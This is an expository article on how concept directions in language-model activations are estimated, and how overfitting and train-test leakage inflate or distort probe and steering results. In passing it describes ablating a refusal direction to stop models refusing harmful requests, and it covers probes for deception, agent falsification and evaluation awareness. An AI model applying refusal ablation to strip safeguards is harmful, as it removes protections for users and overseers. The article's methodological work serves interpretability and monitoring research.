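# Leakage and Overfitting in Concept Directions Estimated from Evaluation Data

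## How concept directions are estimated and used

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space, the space of internal numbers the model computes while it processes text. Researchers estimate the vector from contrasting examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and take it to represent the concept on which the examples differ. For detection, they measure how far a new activation lies along the vector and flag it when the value crosses a threshold. For steering, they add the vector to the activations or remove it from them while the model runs, to change what the model writes. A probe is any simple classifier that reads a property from activations, and the simplest uses one direction and one threshold.

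Probes add little computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses them to detect cyber misuse in user-facing versions of its Gemini models. It is harder to determine what a direction measures. A vector that separates a few dozen examples may do so by chance, because information from the test data influenced it, or because the two groups differ in something besides the concept. Each of these errors arises at a particular step of the procedure.

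### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A stack of layers then updates each list. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running result the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens' streams, and a small neural network, which processes each token's stream separately. Both parts take the stream as input and add their output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

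An activation here is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. This value is a vector h with hundreds of coordinates in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. A prompt of 50 tokens in a model with 40 layers yields 2,000 such vectors. Since attention carries information forward, the vector at the last token can reflect the whole prompt. Single coordinates have no special status, because rotating the entire space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. This is a good reason to look for concepts in directions, which combine many coordinates.

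### Three estimators

The raw material is a contrast set: positive examples, which have the concept, and negative examples, which lack it. The analyst runs the model on all of them and records the activation at a chosen layer and token position. The simplest estimator is the difference of means,

v = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ₋ that of the negative ones. If the examples come in pairs, this equals the average of the paired differences. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that no other constant vector, added to the negative activations, brings them closer to their positive partners in mean squared error.

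The next estimator is the first principal component of the paired differences, the direction along which they vary most:

v = the unit vector u that maximises Var(u · dᵢ), with dᵢ = (−1)ⁱ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

*Representation Engineering* (2023) extracted an honesty direction by applying principal component analysis to the differences between paired activations. The factor (−1)ⁱ flips the sign of every other difference. Principal component analysis first subtracts the average, which without the flips would remove the shift that all the pairs share.

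Logistic regression fits a classifier and takes its weights w as the direction. It minimises, over w and an offset b,

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖², with pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · hᵢ + b)))

where yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and the penalty λ holds the weights down.

An example with invented numbers shows how the three can differ. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and a model answers each of four questions twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to lie.

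| Question | Honest answer | Dishonest answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 4) | (1, 2) | (4, 2) |
| 2 | (6, 2) | (2, −2) | (4, 4) |
| 3 | (7, 5) | (3, 3) | (4, 2) |
| 4 | (6, 5) | (2, 1) | (4, 4) |
| Mean | (6, 4) | (2, 1) | (4, 3) |

The difference of means is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the unit vector û is (0.8, 0.6). The principal component with alternating signs gives the same line (leaving out a rescaling of the differences that *Representation Engineering* also applies). Without the alternation, it points along (0, 1) and ignores the first coordinate, on which all four pairs agree perfectly. Because a straight line separates the eight points, the direction fitted by logistic regression without a penalty tends towards the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. That direction is (2, 1), about ten degrees from the difference of means. Only the honest answer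 to question 1 and the dishonest answer to question 3 determine it.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, criticise logistic regression because it tilts away from the truth direction when another feature overlaps with truth in activation space. The tilt reduces interference from that feature, which helps on data like the training data but can hurt on other data. The measurements mostly fit this account. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) tested true/false probes on a random fifth of the same data. Logistic regression and a related linear classifier were the most accurate, and the difference of means did reasonably well. For a harder test, Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to make systematic arithmetic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. They fitted probes on easy problems without Bob and applied them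 to hard problems with Bob. The difference of means reached an average AUROC (a measure of separation explained below) of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for logistic regression.

For steering, Im and Li also favour the difference of means. When they steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama model towards accepting correction by humans, it chose the intended answer 90% of the time with that vector, 82% with a classifier's weights and 68% with the principal component. But their formula for the principal component omits the alternating signs, so the 68% figure may be weak evidence about the version in *Representation Engineering*.

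### Detection

To score a new activation h, the analyst projects it onto the direction, which gives s(h) = û · h. In the invented example, the honest answers score 6.4, 6.0, 8.6 and 7.8, and the dishonest ones score 2.0, 0.4, 4.2 and 2.2, so the classes do not overlap. The example also includes six answers to new questions. The honest ones lie at (5, 5), (6, 3) and (3, 3) and score 7.0, 6.6 and 4.2. The dishonest ones lie at (1, 1), (3, 1) and (4, 3) and score 1.4, 3.0 and 5.0.

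The usual summary of such scores is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. For example, three honest and three dishonest answers form nine honest-dishonest pairs. If the honest answer scores higher in eight of them and lower in the other, the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

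Unlike AUROC, an alarm requires a threshold. One natural choice is 4.7, the midpoint between the two average scores in the table, with an alarm for any score below it. This catches two of the three lies and raises one false alarm. A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful alarm, because a monitor's operators can usually tolerate few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by tool-using AI agents. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of trajectories containing falsification, but with one that flagged 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

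### Steering

Addition replaces each activation h by h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation, or projecting the direction out, replaces h by h − (û · h)û, which removes the component along the direction. In the example, adding (4, 3) to the dishonest answer at (3, 1) moves it to (7, 4) and raises its score from 3.0 to 8.0. Ablation moves it to (0.6, −0.8), where the score is zero. The arithmetic guarantees both results, but not that the model then writes something different. The effect on the model's output varies a good deal. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that, for several behaviours, a vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

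The best-known successful concept direction is the one for refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) estimated it in 13 open chat models by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones. Ablating the direction at every layer and token position largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

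The method has held up better than the idea that a concept has "a single direction". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly fitted a direction for deception, removed it from the activations and fitted another, finding 20 in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. A direction that works may therefore be one of many, and which one an analyst gets depends on choices made during estimation.

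### The analyst's choices

Estimating a concept direction starts with choosing prompts. *Representation Engineering* asked the model to pretend to be "an honest" or "a dishonest" person making statements about the world, and attached the same true statements to both instructions. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied whether models register that someone is testing them. They used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator.

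Studies also differ in which token positions they use. Heidari and colleagues used the last token of the prompt, while *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) projects every token onto the direction and averages the results. This choice can change the result. In one 49-billion-parameter model, Heidari and colleagues found that the last-token score separated evaluation prompts from ordinary ones only in the earliest layers and then fell to chance, but the average over tokens also separated them in the middle layers. Token position can also change which concept the direction captures. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues that extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction just after it.

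Analysts usually compute a candidate direction at every layer and keep the best. Arditi and colleagues computed one for each combination of layer and token position after the instruction, then picked the vector that best switched refusal off and on with little other change in behaviour. Mallen and Belrose preferred a fixed rule, taking the earliest layer whose AUROC minus 0.5 was at least 95% of the best layer's.

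A difference of means has a definite sign, but a principal component can point either way, so Mallen and Belrose reversed a direction whenever its AUROC on labelled validation data fell below 0.5. Problems arise when the sign changes between layers or datasets. Heidari and colleagues saw AUROC drop below chance at several layers, especially in the Olmo models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* plots the absolute distance from 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.2 looks as good as 0.8. But at an AUROC of 0.2, a detector with its sign already fixed would rank 80% of pairs of positive and negative examples in the wrong order.

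For steering, the analyst must also choose the strength. Im and Li tried six multipliers between 0.5 and 3 on validation data and kept the best. Heidari and colleagues scaled their vector to the average size of the model's activations and varied the strength, α, over a range no wider than −1 to 1. Too much strength breaks the model. At some combinations of layer and strength, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 returned empty responses.

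The last step is to choose a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs to minimise a weighted sum of errors on validation data, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic. Monitors that don't use a single direction also need a threshold. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, score every token with a small recurrent network of about 350,000 parameters, which keeps a running memory of the conversation. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, and the monitor then detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test data.

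### Three sets of data and three errors

Because there are so many choices to make, analysts divide the data into three sets. They compute the direction from activations on the estimation set. They use the selection set, which many papers call the validation set, to choose layers, positions, signs, strengths and thresholds. They use the test set once, to measure final performance after every choice is fixed. Tan and colleagues used 40% of each dataset for estimation, 10% for selection and 50% for testing. Arditi and colleagues estimated from 128 instructions of each kind, selected on 32, and filtered both sets so that neither overlapped with the evaluation data. Kramár and colleagues kept each prompt in a single set and also took the test data from different distributions than the data used to set the threshold.

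Sampling noise is the error that comes from having few examples. In the invented data, question 1 alone gives the direction (4, 2) and question 2 alone gives (4, 4), which are 18 degrees apart. Thousands of dimensions allow many more such accidents, and a direction can fit the chance features of its estimation set almost perfectly. *Representation Engineering* reports in an appendix that, with few examples, some runs fall well below the average accuracy because the sampled examples happen to share a superficial feature. An ordinary held-out split exposes this error. The AUROC was 1 for the classes in the table and 0.89 for the six new answers, although with only six answers the drop could itself be luck.

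Leakage is any path by which information from the test set influences the direction or the choices about it. If an analyst looks at the six new scores and moves the threshold from 4.7 to 4.0, the false alarm disappears and both catches remain, but the improved result describes only those six answers. A test question that rewords an estimation question would similarly inflate the result, even if nobody looked at the test scores. A held-out score reveals leakage only if the split is clean, meaning that the test examples played no part in any earlier step and share no underlying question, request or conversation with the examples that did. Otherwise, the held-out score rises along with the other scores.

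A confound is a property other than the concept that differs between the two halves of the contrast set. Suppose that in the example the first coordinate reflects honesty, the second reflects only the length of the answer, and the honest answers were longer. The direction (0.8, 0.6) then depends heavily on length, so a long lie at (2, 8) scores 6.4 and is classified as honest. This problem does not show up on the test set, because the honest answers there are also longer. On those six answers, length alone has an AUROC of 0.89, the same as the full direction, and the honesty coordinate alone has an AUROC of 0.83.

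Heidari and colleagues drew their test prompts from real conversations in WildChat and evaluation questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. Their directions reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models, and they take a comparison with random directions as confirmation that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness. But a random direction has no particular relation to any difference between WildChat and MASK, whether in topic, style or length, so the comparison cannot show which difference the probe responds to. More data of the same kind or a cleaner split would not solve this problem.

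Researchers can expose a confound by testing a direction on data where the confound's correlation with the concept is reversed. Marks and Tegmark worried that a supposed truth direction might only track how probable the text is. Among their statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", truth had a correlation of +0.85 with the probability that a Llama model assigned to the text. Any random split of those statements would preserve this correlation in both parts. When "not" was inserted into the same statements, the correlation was −0.63, so a probe for probable text would tend to mark the false statements as true.

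## Why a direction fitted to few examples separates them too well

A difference of means contains a small error in every coordinate. With thousands of coordinates, these errors can add up to a vector much longer than the true difference between the classes. The direction then separates the examples it was computed from almost perfectly but barely separates new ones.

### The arithmetic of a difference of means

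Suppose each class has n examples, and each activation is the true mean of its class plus independent normal noise with standard deviation s in each of d coordinates. The true means are a distance D apart, where D and all lengths below are measured in units of s.

Averaging n examples reduces the variance of the noise in each coordinate from 1 to 1/n. Subtracting one average from the other to get v adds their variances, which gives 2/n. Over d coordinates, the error in v therefore has an expected squared length of 2d/n. This error is equally likely to point in any direction, so in thousands of dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to the true difference. By Pythagoras' theorem, the length of v is about √(D² + 2d/n).

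That length is also the separation on the estimation data. The vector v runs from one class average to the other, so the averages lie exactly this far apart along it, and single examples still scatter around their average with a standard deviation of about 1. New examples scatter just as much, but their averages differ only by the true difference, most of which may be perpendicular to v. So:

separation on the estimation data ≈ √(D² + 2d/n)

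separation on new data ≈ D² / √(D² + 2d/n)

The second expression equals D times the cosine of the angle between v and the true difference. The AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The difference between their scores is normal, with a mean equal to the separation and a variance of 2, so the AUROC is Φ(separation / √2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

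The residual stream of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has width d = 4,096. With 50 examples per class and random labels, D = 0, but the classes in the estimation data are still separated by √(8192/50) = 12.8 standard deviations. This gives an AUROC indistinguishable from 1 on the estimation data, but 0.5 on new data. The table compares this case with a real concept at D = 2, for which the best possible AUROC is 0.92.

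| Examples per class | Random labels, estimation data | D = 2, estimation data | D = 2, new data | Cosine with true direction (D = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| 5,000 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Even with 1,000 examples per class, the score on the estimation data barely distinguishes a real concept from random labels. The score also falls towards 0.92 as the direction improves, when it should rise.

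Statisticians met this problem in tumour classification, where a study might measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. In *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, Fan and Fan (2008) proved a bound on the error rate that, for equal classes and uncorrelated noise, reduces to 1 − Φ(½ D² / √(D² + 2d/n)). At D = 2 and n = 50, this gives an error rate of 44%, compared with 16% for the true direction. They proposed keeping only the genes that differ most between the classes. This suits activations less well, because there is no reason to expect a concept in the residual stream to align with a few coordinates.

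When the classes differ in size, 2/n becomes 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, so most of the error comes from the smaller class. Ten positive examples and 1,000 negative ones give an estimate about as noisy as 20 of each. Ordinary text is easy to collect, but more of it cannot make up for a shortage of deceptive answers.

### Why logistic regression can fit any labels

The difference of means overfits even without an objective that rewards separating the examples. Logistic regression has such an objective, and in enough dimensions it always separates them. For example, if three points in a plane do not lie on one line, a straight line can separate the two classes under all eight possible labellings. With four points, a line can do this for at most 14 of the 16 labellings.

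Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. For N points in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The points must be in general position, meaning that no more of them share a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface than is unavoidable. When N is at most d + 1, the sum includes every term and equals 2ᴺ, which is all the labellings there are. One hundred activations in 4,096 dimensions are far below that limit, so logistic regression can separate them under any labels at all.

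Almost all labellings remain separable somewhat above the limit. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, explain that large samples with balanced random labels stop being separable when there are twice as many points as dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, that is about 4,100 examples per class. Candès and Sur proved that this threshold is higher when the labels depend on the data. Unbalanced labels also raise it. With 90% of the examples in one class, the classes start to overlap at about four points per dimension.

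On separable data, logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution. Once a set of weights classifies every example correctly, doubling the weights makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so the weights grow as long as training continues. Their direction approaches the one that separates the classes by the widest gap, as in the previous section's invented example.

### What regularisation changes

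A penalty on the weights stops this growth but also changes the direction. When the penalty is very strong, the weights stay near zero, every predicted probability stays near one half, and each example affects the weights equally. With balanced classes, the resulting direction is along the difference of means. Similarly, Im and Li observe that without a penalty, the first training step from zero goes roughly along the difference of means, and later steps can depart from it, especially when there are few samples. Weakening the penalty or training longer therefore moves the direction from the difference of means towards the one with the widest gap between the classes.

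The best penalty strength depends on the noise. In simulations with balanced classes and equal, uncorrelated noise in every coordinate, *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) found that the error approached the theoretical optimum as the penalty grew without limit, so the difference of means is the right choice for such data. On two standard image sets, handwritten digits and clothing, the best penalty was finite. When the noise is uneven, a classifier can improve on the difference of means by giving less weight to noisy directions.

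Training all the way to the widest gap between classes can increase the error on new data. Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, trained logistic regression on 972 simulated examples in 3,888 dimensions, with a tenth of the labels flipped. The error on new data fell at first, then rose as training approached a perfect fit. They also proved that, when the dimension grows slightly faster than the number of examples n, the avoidable error of any perfectly separating direction can shrink as slowly as 1/log n, which only halves between a thousand examples and a million. Their stopping rule uses the length of the ideal weight vector, which is unknown in practice, so the analyst has to choose the penalty or stopping time using the selection set.

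Regularisation does not make the score on the estimation data trustworthy. Even the strongest penalty only turns the fitted direction into the difference of means, which separated 50 randomly labelled examples per class by 12.8 standard deviations.

### Effective dimension

The figures for d = 4,096 are too pessimistic for most real activations, which vary a great deal in some directions and very little in others. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the effective dimension is

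d_eff = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The effective dimension d_eff equals d when all the variances are equal, and it equals 100 when 100 directions share all the variance evenly. For random labels, the formula for the estimation data still holds with d_eff in place of d. For a real concept, both formulas hold if the noise along the concept's direction is about as large as in the directions that carry most of the variance. With an effective dimension of 100 and 50 examples per class, random labels give an AUROC of 0.92 on the estimation data, and a concept with D = 2 gives 0.84 on new data instead of 0.59.

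Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study how much a direction varies when it is fitted to separate examples of a concept from N random examples. For the difference of means, the variance of the vector is the total variance of the random examples' activations divided by N, whatever the number of coordinates. They found roughly the same 1/N decline for logistic regression and support vector machines, on image, tabular and text data and on image-text models. But they hold the concept examples fixed, often at a few dozen, so their figures omit the noise from those examples, which does not shrink as N grows.

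The number of examples an analyst needs then depends on the ratio of the squared distance between the class means to the total variance. In the simple model with D = 1, this ratio is 1/d. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), Noël compared activations on test questions with activations on real user requests and measured a ratio 100 to 1,000 times larger. With a ratio that large, an analyst needs far fewer examples than the table suggests.

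A low effective dimension does not stop logistic regression without a penalty from separating a small set of examples. Candès and Sur point out that stretching or squeezing the space leaves separable data separable. A direction with almost no variance is therefore as useful for fitting random labels as any other, and 100 activations in 4,096 dimensions remain separable under any labels even if their effective dimension is 10.

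### Matched pairs

Much of the noise in an activation comes from the content of the text. A question about tax law and a question about football produce very different activations whether the answer is honest or not. If the honest examples happen to include more tax law, the difference of means will partly reflect tax law too.

Matched pairs reduce this error. When the same question appears once in each half of the contrast set, its content contributes equally to both averages and cancels in the subtraction. The estimation noise falls from 2d/n to 2d(1 − ρ)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the two members of a pair. If shared content accounts for 90% of the variance, 50 matched pairs give as good a direction as 500 unmatched examples per class. With 50 pairs, D = 2 and d = 4,096, matching raises the AUROC on new data from 0.59 to 0.73. The AUROC cannot exceed 0.92 at this D, because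 each new example is scored without its partner and its content still adds noise.

If every pair differs by the same vector, a single pair is enough to find the direction. Noël came close to this case by wrapping identical task text in each combination of six ways of telling a model it was under evaluation and six ways of telling it that it was in ordinary use. Across ten models, the direction from one task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set. On a contrast set released by Archit Manek, in which the surface form of the items varies, the cosine for one item was only 0.138.

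The high figure needs careful reading, however, because every pair in Noël's set contains the same two wrappers, so each additional task mostly repeats the same measurement. Hundreds of tasks can give a very precise estimate of the difference between those two texts, but the set still contains only one wording per side.

### Testing stability

Analysts can measure sampling noise by splitting the estimation set into two random halves, computing a direction from each and taking the cosine between them. Each content group must stay within one half, or shared content will inflate the cosine. Under the simple model, a split-half cosine of c implies a cosine of √(2c / (1 + c)) between the full-set direction and the direction from unlimited data. Manek's contrast set had a split-half cosine of 0.931, which gives 0.98, so averaging can produce a stable direction even when single items are nearly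 useless.

The most detailed convergence curves come from a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025). Braun used 36 datasets of questions about behaviours and opinions, each question with one answer that matches the target behaviour and one that does not. For each dataset, he computed a reference vector from 500 matched pairs at layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, then compared it with vectors from 25 random subsets at each size from 15 to 150 pairs. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity was above 0.9 at 100 pairs and above 0.95 at 150.

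These cosines are slightly inflated because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Even with pure noise, a subset of 150 pairs would have a cosine of √(150/500), or about 0.55, with the reference. In the simple model, a cosine of 0.95 with the reference means about 0.93 with the direction from unlimited data, which is still a good estimate. In the spherical model, it would take about 8,700 unmatched examples per class to reach even 0.9.

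Smaller samples give much less stable vectors. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) report that vectors from 5 to 30 samples varied so much that the variation hid any differences between prompt types. Vectors from 200 to 500 samples agreed at a cosine above 0.99, although two random draws of 500 from a dataset of 1,000 would share about half their samples. The 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used for evaluation awareness fall in the unstable range, unless they are as closely matched as Noël's.

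The right number of examples also depends on the concept and the model. In Braun's thesis, vectors tended to converge faster on datasets where steering worked well, because the paired differences in those datasets pointed in similar directions. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) ran a similar test on vectors for 28 languages in six newer models. The cosine similarity between the 100-sentence and 1,000-sentence vectors, averaged over layers, was about 0.96 for the worst language in the Aya models and 0.86 for the worst in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Vectors from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 were no less stable than those from the smaller models, as one would expect if total variance matters more than the number of coordinates.

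An estimated direction can have a high cosine with the true direction and still detect the concept poorly, because the remaining error lies mostly in the directions with the largest variance, where it does the most harm. Suppose a concept has D = 2 along a low-variance direction, and the estimate tilts towards a direction with ten times the standard deviation. At a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction, the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.66. Analysts therefore need the AUROC on held-out data as well as the split-half cosine.

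Stability also does not show what a direction represents. In all these formulas, D is the distance between the class means, whatever causes it. In the invented example, the honest answers were also longer. Thousands more answers like those would bring the split-half cosine close to 1, but length would still be mixed into the direction. Matched pairs would not fix this, because they cancel only what the two answers in a pair share, and every pair in the example differs in length. In Noël's data, directions from separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, but directions from different wordings of the same contrast had a cosine of only 0.37.

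## How test examples get into the direction

A direction separates the examples used to estimate it better than it separates new ones. If the test set contains some of those examples, or others closely related to them, the test score partly measures fit to the data used for estimation. Leakage between related examples can also lower the score, sometimes below chance, so a poor result doesn't prove that the split was free of leakage.

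### What a related example does to the score

The simple model from the previous section gives the size of the effect. Suppose each test example has one relative in the estimation set, meaning an example that shares its underlying request or passage. Let ρ again be the share of the noise variance that comes from shared content. The relative makes up 1/n of its class average, so v contains 1/n of the shared content, and the test example lines up with that part of v. A positive relative adds about ρd/n to the test example's dot product with v, and a negative relative subtracts as much. The separation on the test data becomes

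(D² ± 2ρd/n) / √(D² + 2d/n)

with a plus sign if relatives have the same label and a minus sign if they have opposite labels. At ρ = 0, this is the earlier formula for new data. At ρ = 1 with the plus sign, the test examples are exact copies, and the result is the earlier formula for the estimation data. The table gives the AUROC for ρ = 0.9 and an effective dimension of 100.

| Examples per class | Concept | No relatives | Relatives with the same label | Relatives with the opposite label |
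|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None (random labels) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 50 | D = 2 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| 500 | None (random labels) | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 500 | D = 2 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With 50 examples per class, a leak can make a direction fitted to random labels look like a good detector, or make a real concept look like noise. With 500 per class, a leak changes the real concept's score by only 0.02. If one test example in ten has a related example in the estimation set, only the scores of that tenth shift. These figures are for difference-of-means directions. Logistic regression can fit a small estimation set much more closely, so a leak can affect its scores more.

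### Repeated items, paraphrases and translations

The most obvious leak occurs when an analyst computes a direction from 100 answers and reports its AUROC on the same 100. Few analysts would do this on purpose, but overlap can also come from the source data. *MMLU*, a test of general knowledge, comes with about 90,000 auxiliary training questions, and *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) notes that many of them also appear in other benchmarks. A probe fitted on those questions could later be tested on some of the same ones. Heidari and colleagues avoided direct overlap by writing their 16 pairs separately from the four datasets on which they scored the direction.

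Paraphrases and translations are harder to find than copies because a search for identical text misses them. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used scenarios in Chinese and English and ran the two languages separately so that no translation of a test scenario could enter the training data.

A few repeated items do little harm. Noël examined a set of 400 items for detecting evaluation awareness and found 395 distinct texts. A classifier that used only word counts reached an AUROC of 0.994 in five-fold cross-validation, which uses each fifth of the data in turn as the test set. Keeping identical texts in the same fifth lowered the score to 0.993. The drop was small because at most ten of the 400 items had a copy. The score stayed high because the two classes differ in surface form, which grouping copies cannot change.

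### Matched pairs on opposite sides of the split

Matched pairs reduce estimation noise, but only if both members stay on the same side of the split. If an analyst shuffles the rows before splitting them, many test examples will have a near-copy with the opposite label in the estimation set.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) measured how separating paired examples affects a probe for conflicts between a supplied passage and the model's own knowledge. Each pair had one example with a conflict and one without. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, far below chance, when a random split separated the pairs, and 56% when each pair stayed together. An analyst who used the leaky scores from the random split to choose a layer could therefore reject a usable one.

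*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects two errors of this kind in its earlier versions. Kirin used probes to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. One probe, which scored each reply separately, had labelled only 21.75% of replies correctly, and Kirin had taken this as evidence that the model stores preference only as a comparison. With the data split by pair, the probe labelled 54.9% correctly, so its accuracy no longer supported that claim.

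The other probe used the difference between the two replies, and its accuracy fell from 84.5% to 61.5%, which means that here the leak had raised the score. Swapping the replies reverses the sign of both the difference and the label, so for a linear probe without an offset, the swapped pair is the same example. Test rows derived from training pairs can therefore repeat the training data even when no row appears twice. Kirin also changed the truncation of long conversations, and estimates that the truncation used in the second version had lowered accuracy by four to five points, so the 23-point drop is not an exact measure of the leak.

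Shuffling pairs instead of rows fixes this. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does so for 600 prompts that contrast immediate and long-term preferences, assigning 80% of the pairs to training and the rest to testing.

### Many rows from one text

Training a probe on every token turns 100 conversations of 200 tokens each into 20,000 rows. A random split of those rows puts nearly every conversation in both the training and test sets, so the probe can score well by recognising the topics of conversations it was trained on. The problem is familiar in medicine. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) points out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are only 30 independent units if the aim is to predict results for new people.

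Treating tokens as independent also understates the uncertainty. If tokens in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.5, a conversation of 200 tokens gives about as much information for estimating an average as two independent rows, so the 20,000 rows are equivalent to about 200 independent ones.

Templates also turn one request into several rows. Suppose an analyst wraps the request "Explain how to pick a lock" once as a benchmark question and once as a casual message. For a harmfulness probe, both versions have the same label, so putting one in the training set and the other in the test set can inflate the test score. The same split can lower the score of an evaluation-awareness probe, because the versions have opposite labels when the label is whether the wrapper signals an evaluation.

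### Preprocessing on all the data

Before fitting a probe, analysts often subtract the average activation, rescale each coordinate or reduce the data to its principal components. If they compute the average, scaling factors or components from the whole dataset, the test examples influence those values.

Centring does not change a difference-of-means direction, because subtracting the same vector from every activation leaves the difference between the class averages unchanged. It shifts all the test scores equally, which preserves the AUROC but can move scores across a fixed alarm threshold. Rescaling and principal component analysis change the direction, but neither uses the labels.

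Steps that use labels are more dangerous. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this on a dataset of 200 random examples with 10,000 random features and random labels. The code uses all the examples to pick the 25 features most closely related to the labels, then splits the data. A classifier reaches 76% accuracy on the test part, although nothing better than 50% is possible on new data. An analyst would make the same mistake by choosing the neurons that best separate the full contrast set before splitting it.

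Yang and colleagues built a program that checks code for such errors, and it flagged nearly 30% of more than 100,000 public notebooks. It treats operations that process one row at a time as safe and operations that combine rows as suspicious. By this rule, an analyst can run a fixed language model on every prompt before splitting, but should compute averages and scalers on the estimation set alone. The program cannot detect that two rows belong to the same pair or conversation, because that depends on what the data mean.

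### Metadata that reveals the label

Suppose a file lists 500 harmful requests followed by 500 harmless ones, and a template adds each request's position to its prompt, as in "Item 137 of 1,000". Any number up to 500 then indicates a harmful request. The numbering creates this confound, so no split of the data removes it.

The order of the replies can also reveal the label. Kirin's first version included a more complex evaluator that read both replies, and Kirin tested it with the preferred reply always first. The evaluator's accuracy appeared to be 95.2%. Rerunning that test gave 94.9%, but accuracy fell to 19.2% when the replies were swapped, because the evaluator had mostly learned to favour the first reply. Averaging over both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7%.

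*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) describes a loading error that returned placeholder text for some contrast pairs, so a probe could get a perfect AUROC by detecting the placeholder. In another check, the same safety classifier supplied the labels and served as a baseline, so it was guaranteed to score 1.00.

### A flawed split and its repair

Li and colleagues' main experiments also had two leaks. They wanted to predict from a model's activations whether its response to a request would be unsafe. In one group of experiments, they put the requests in benchmark-style or casual wrappers. For each model, they trained a supervised reader, a logistic regression probe, on 600 rows and tested it on 400 others. They split the data by row even though requests repeated across rows, so the same request could appear in both the training and test sets. The item numbers in the benchmark-style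 wrappers were also correlated with the labels. The highest AUROC for unsafe responses across all layers and reading positions was 0.941.

One of their safeguards was to replace words with synonyms, which lowered the AUROC by only 0.7 points. This test could not have detected the numbering because it left the numbered wrappers intact.

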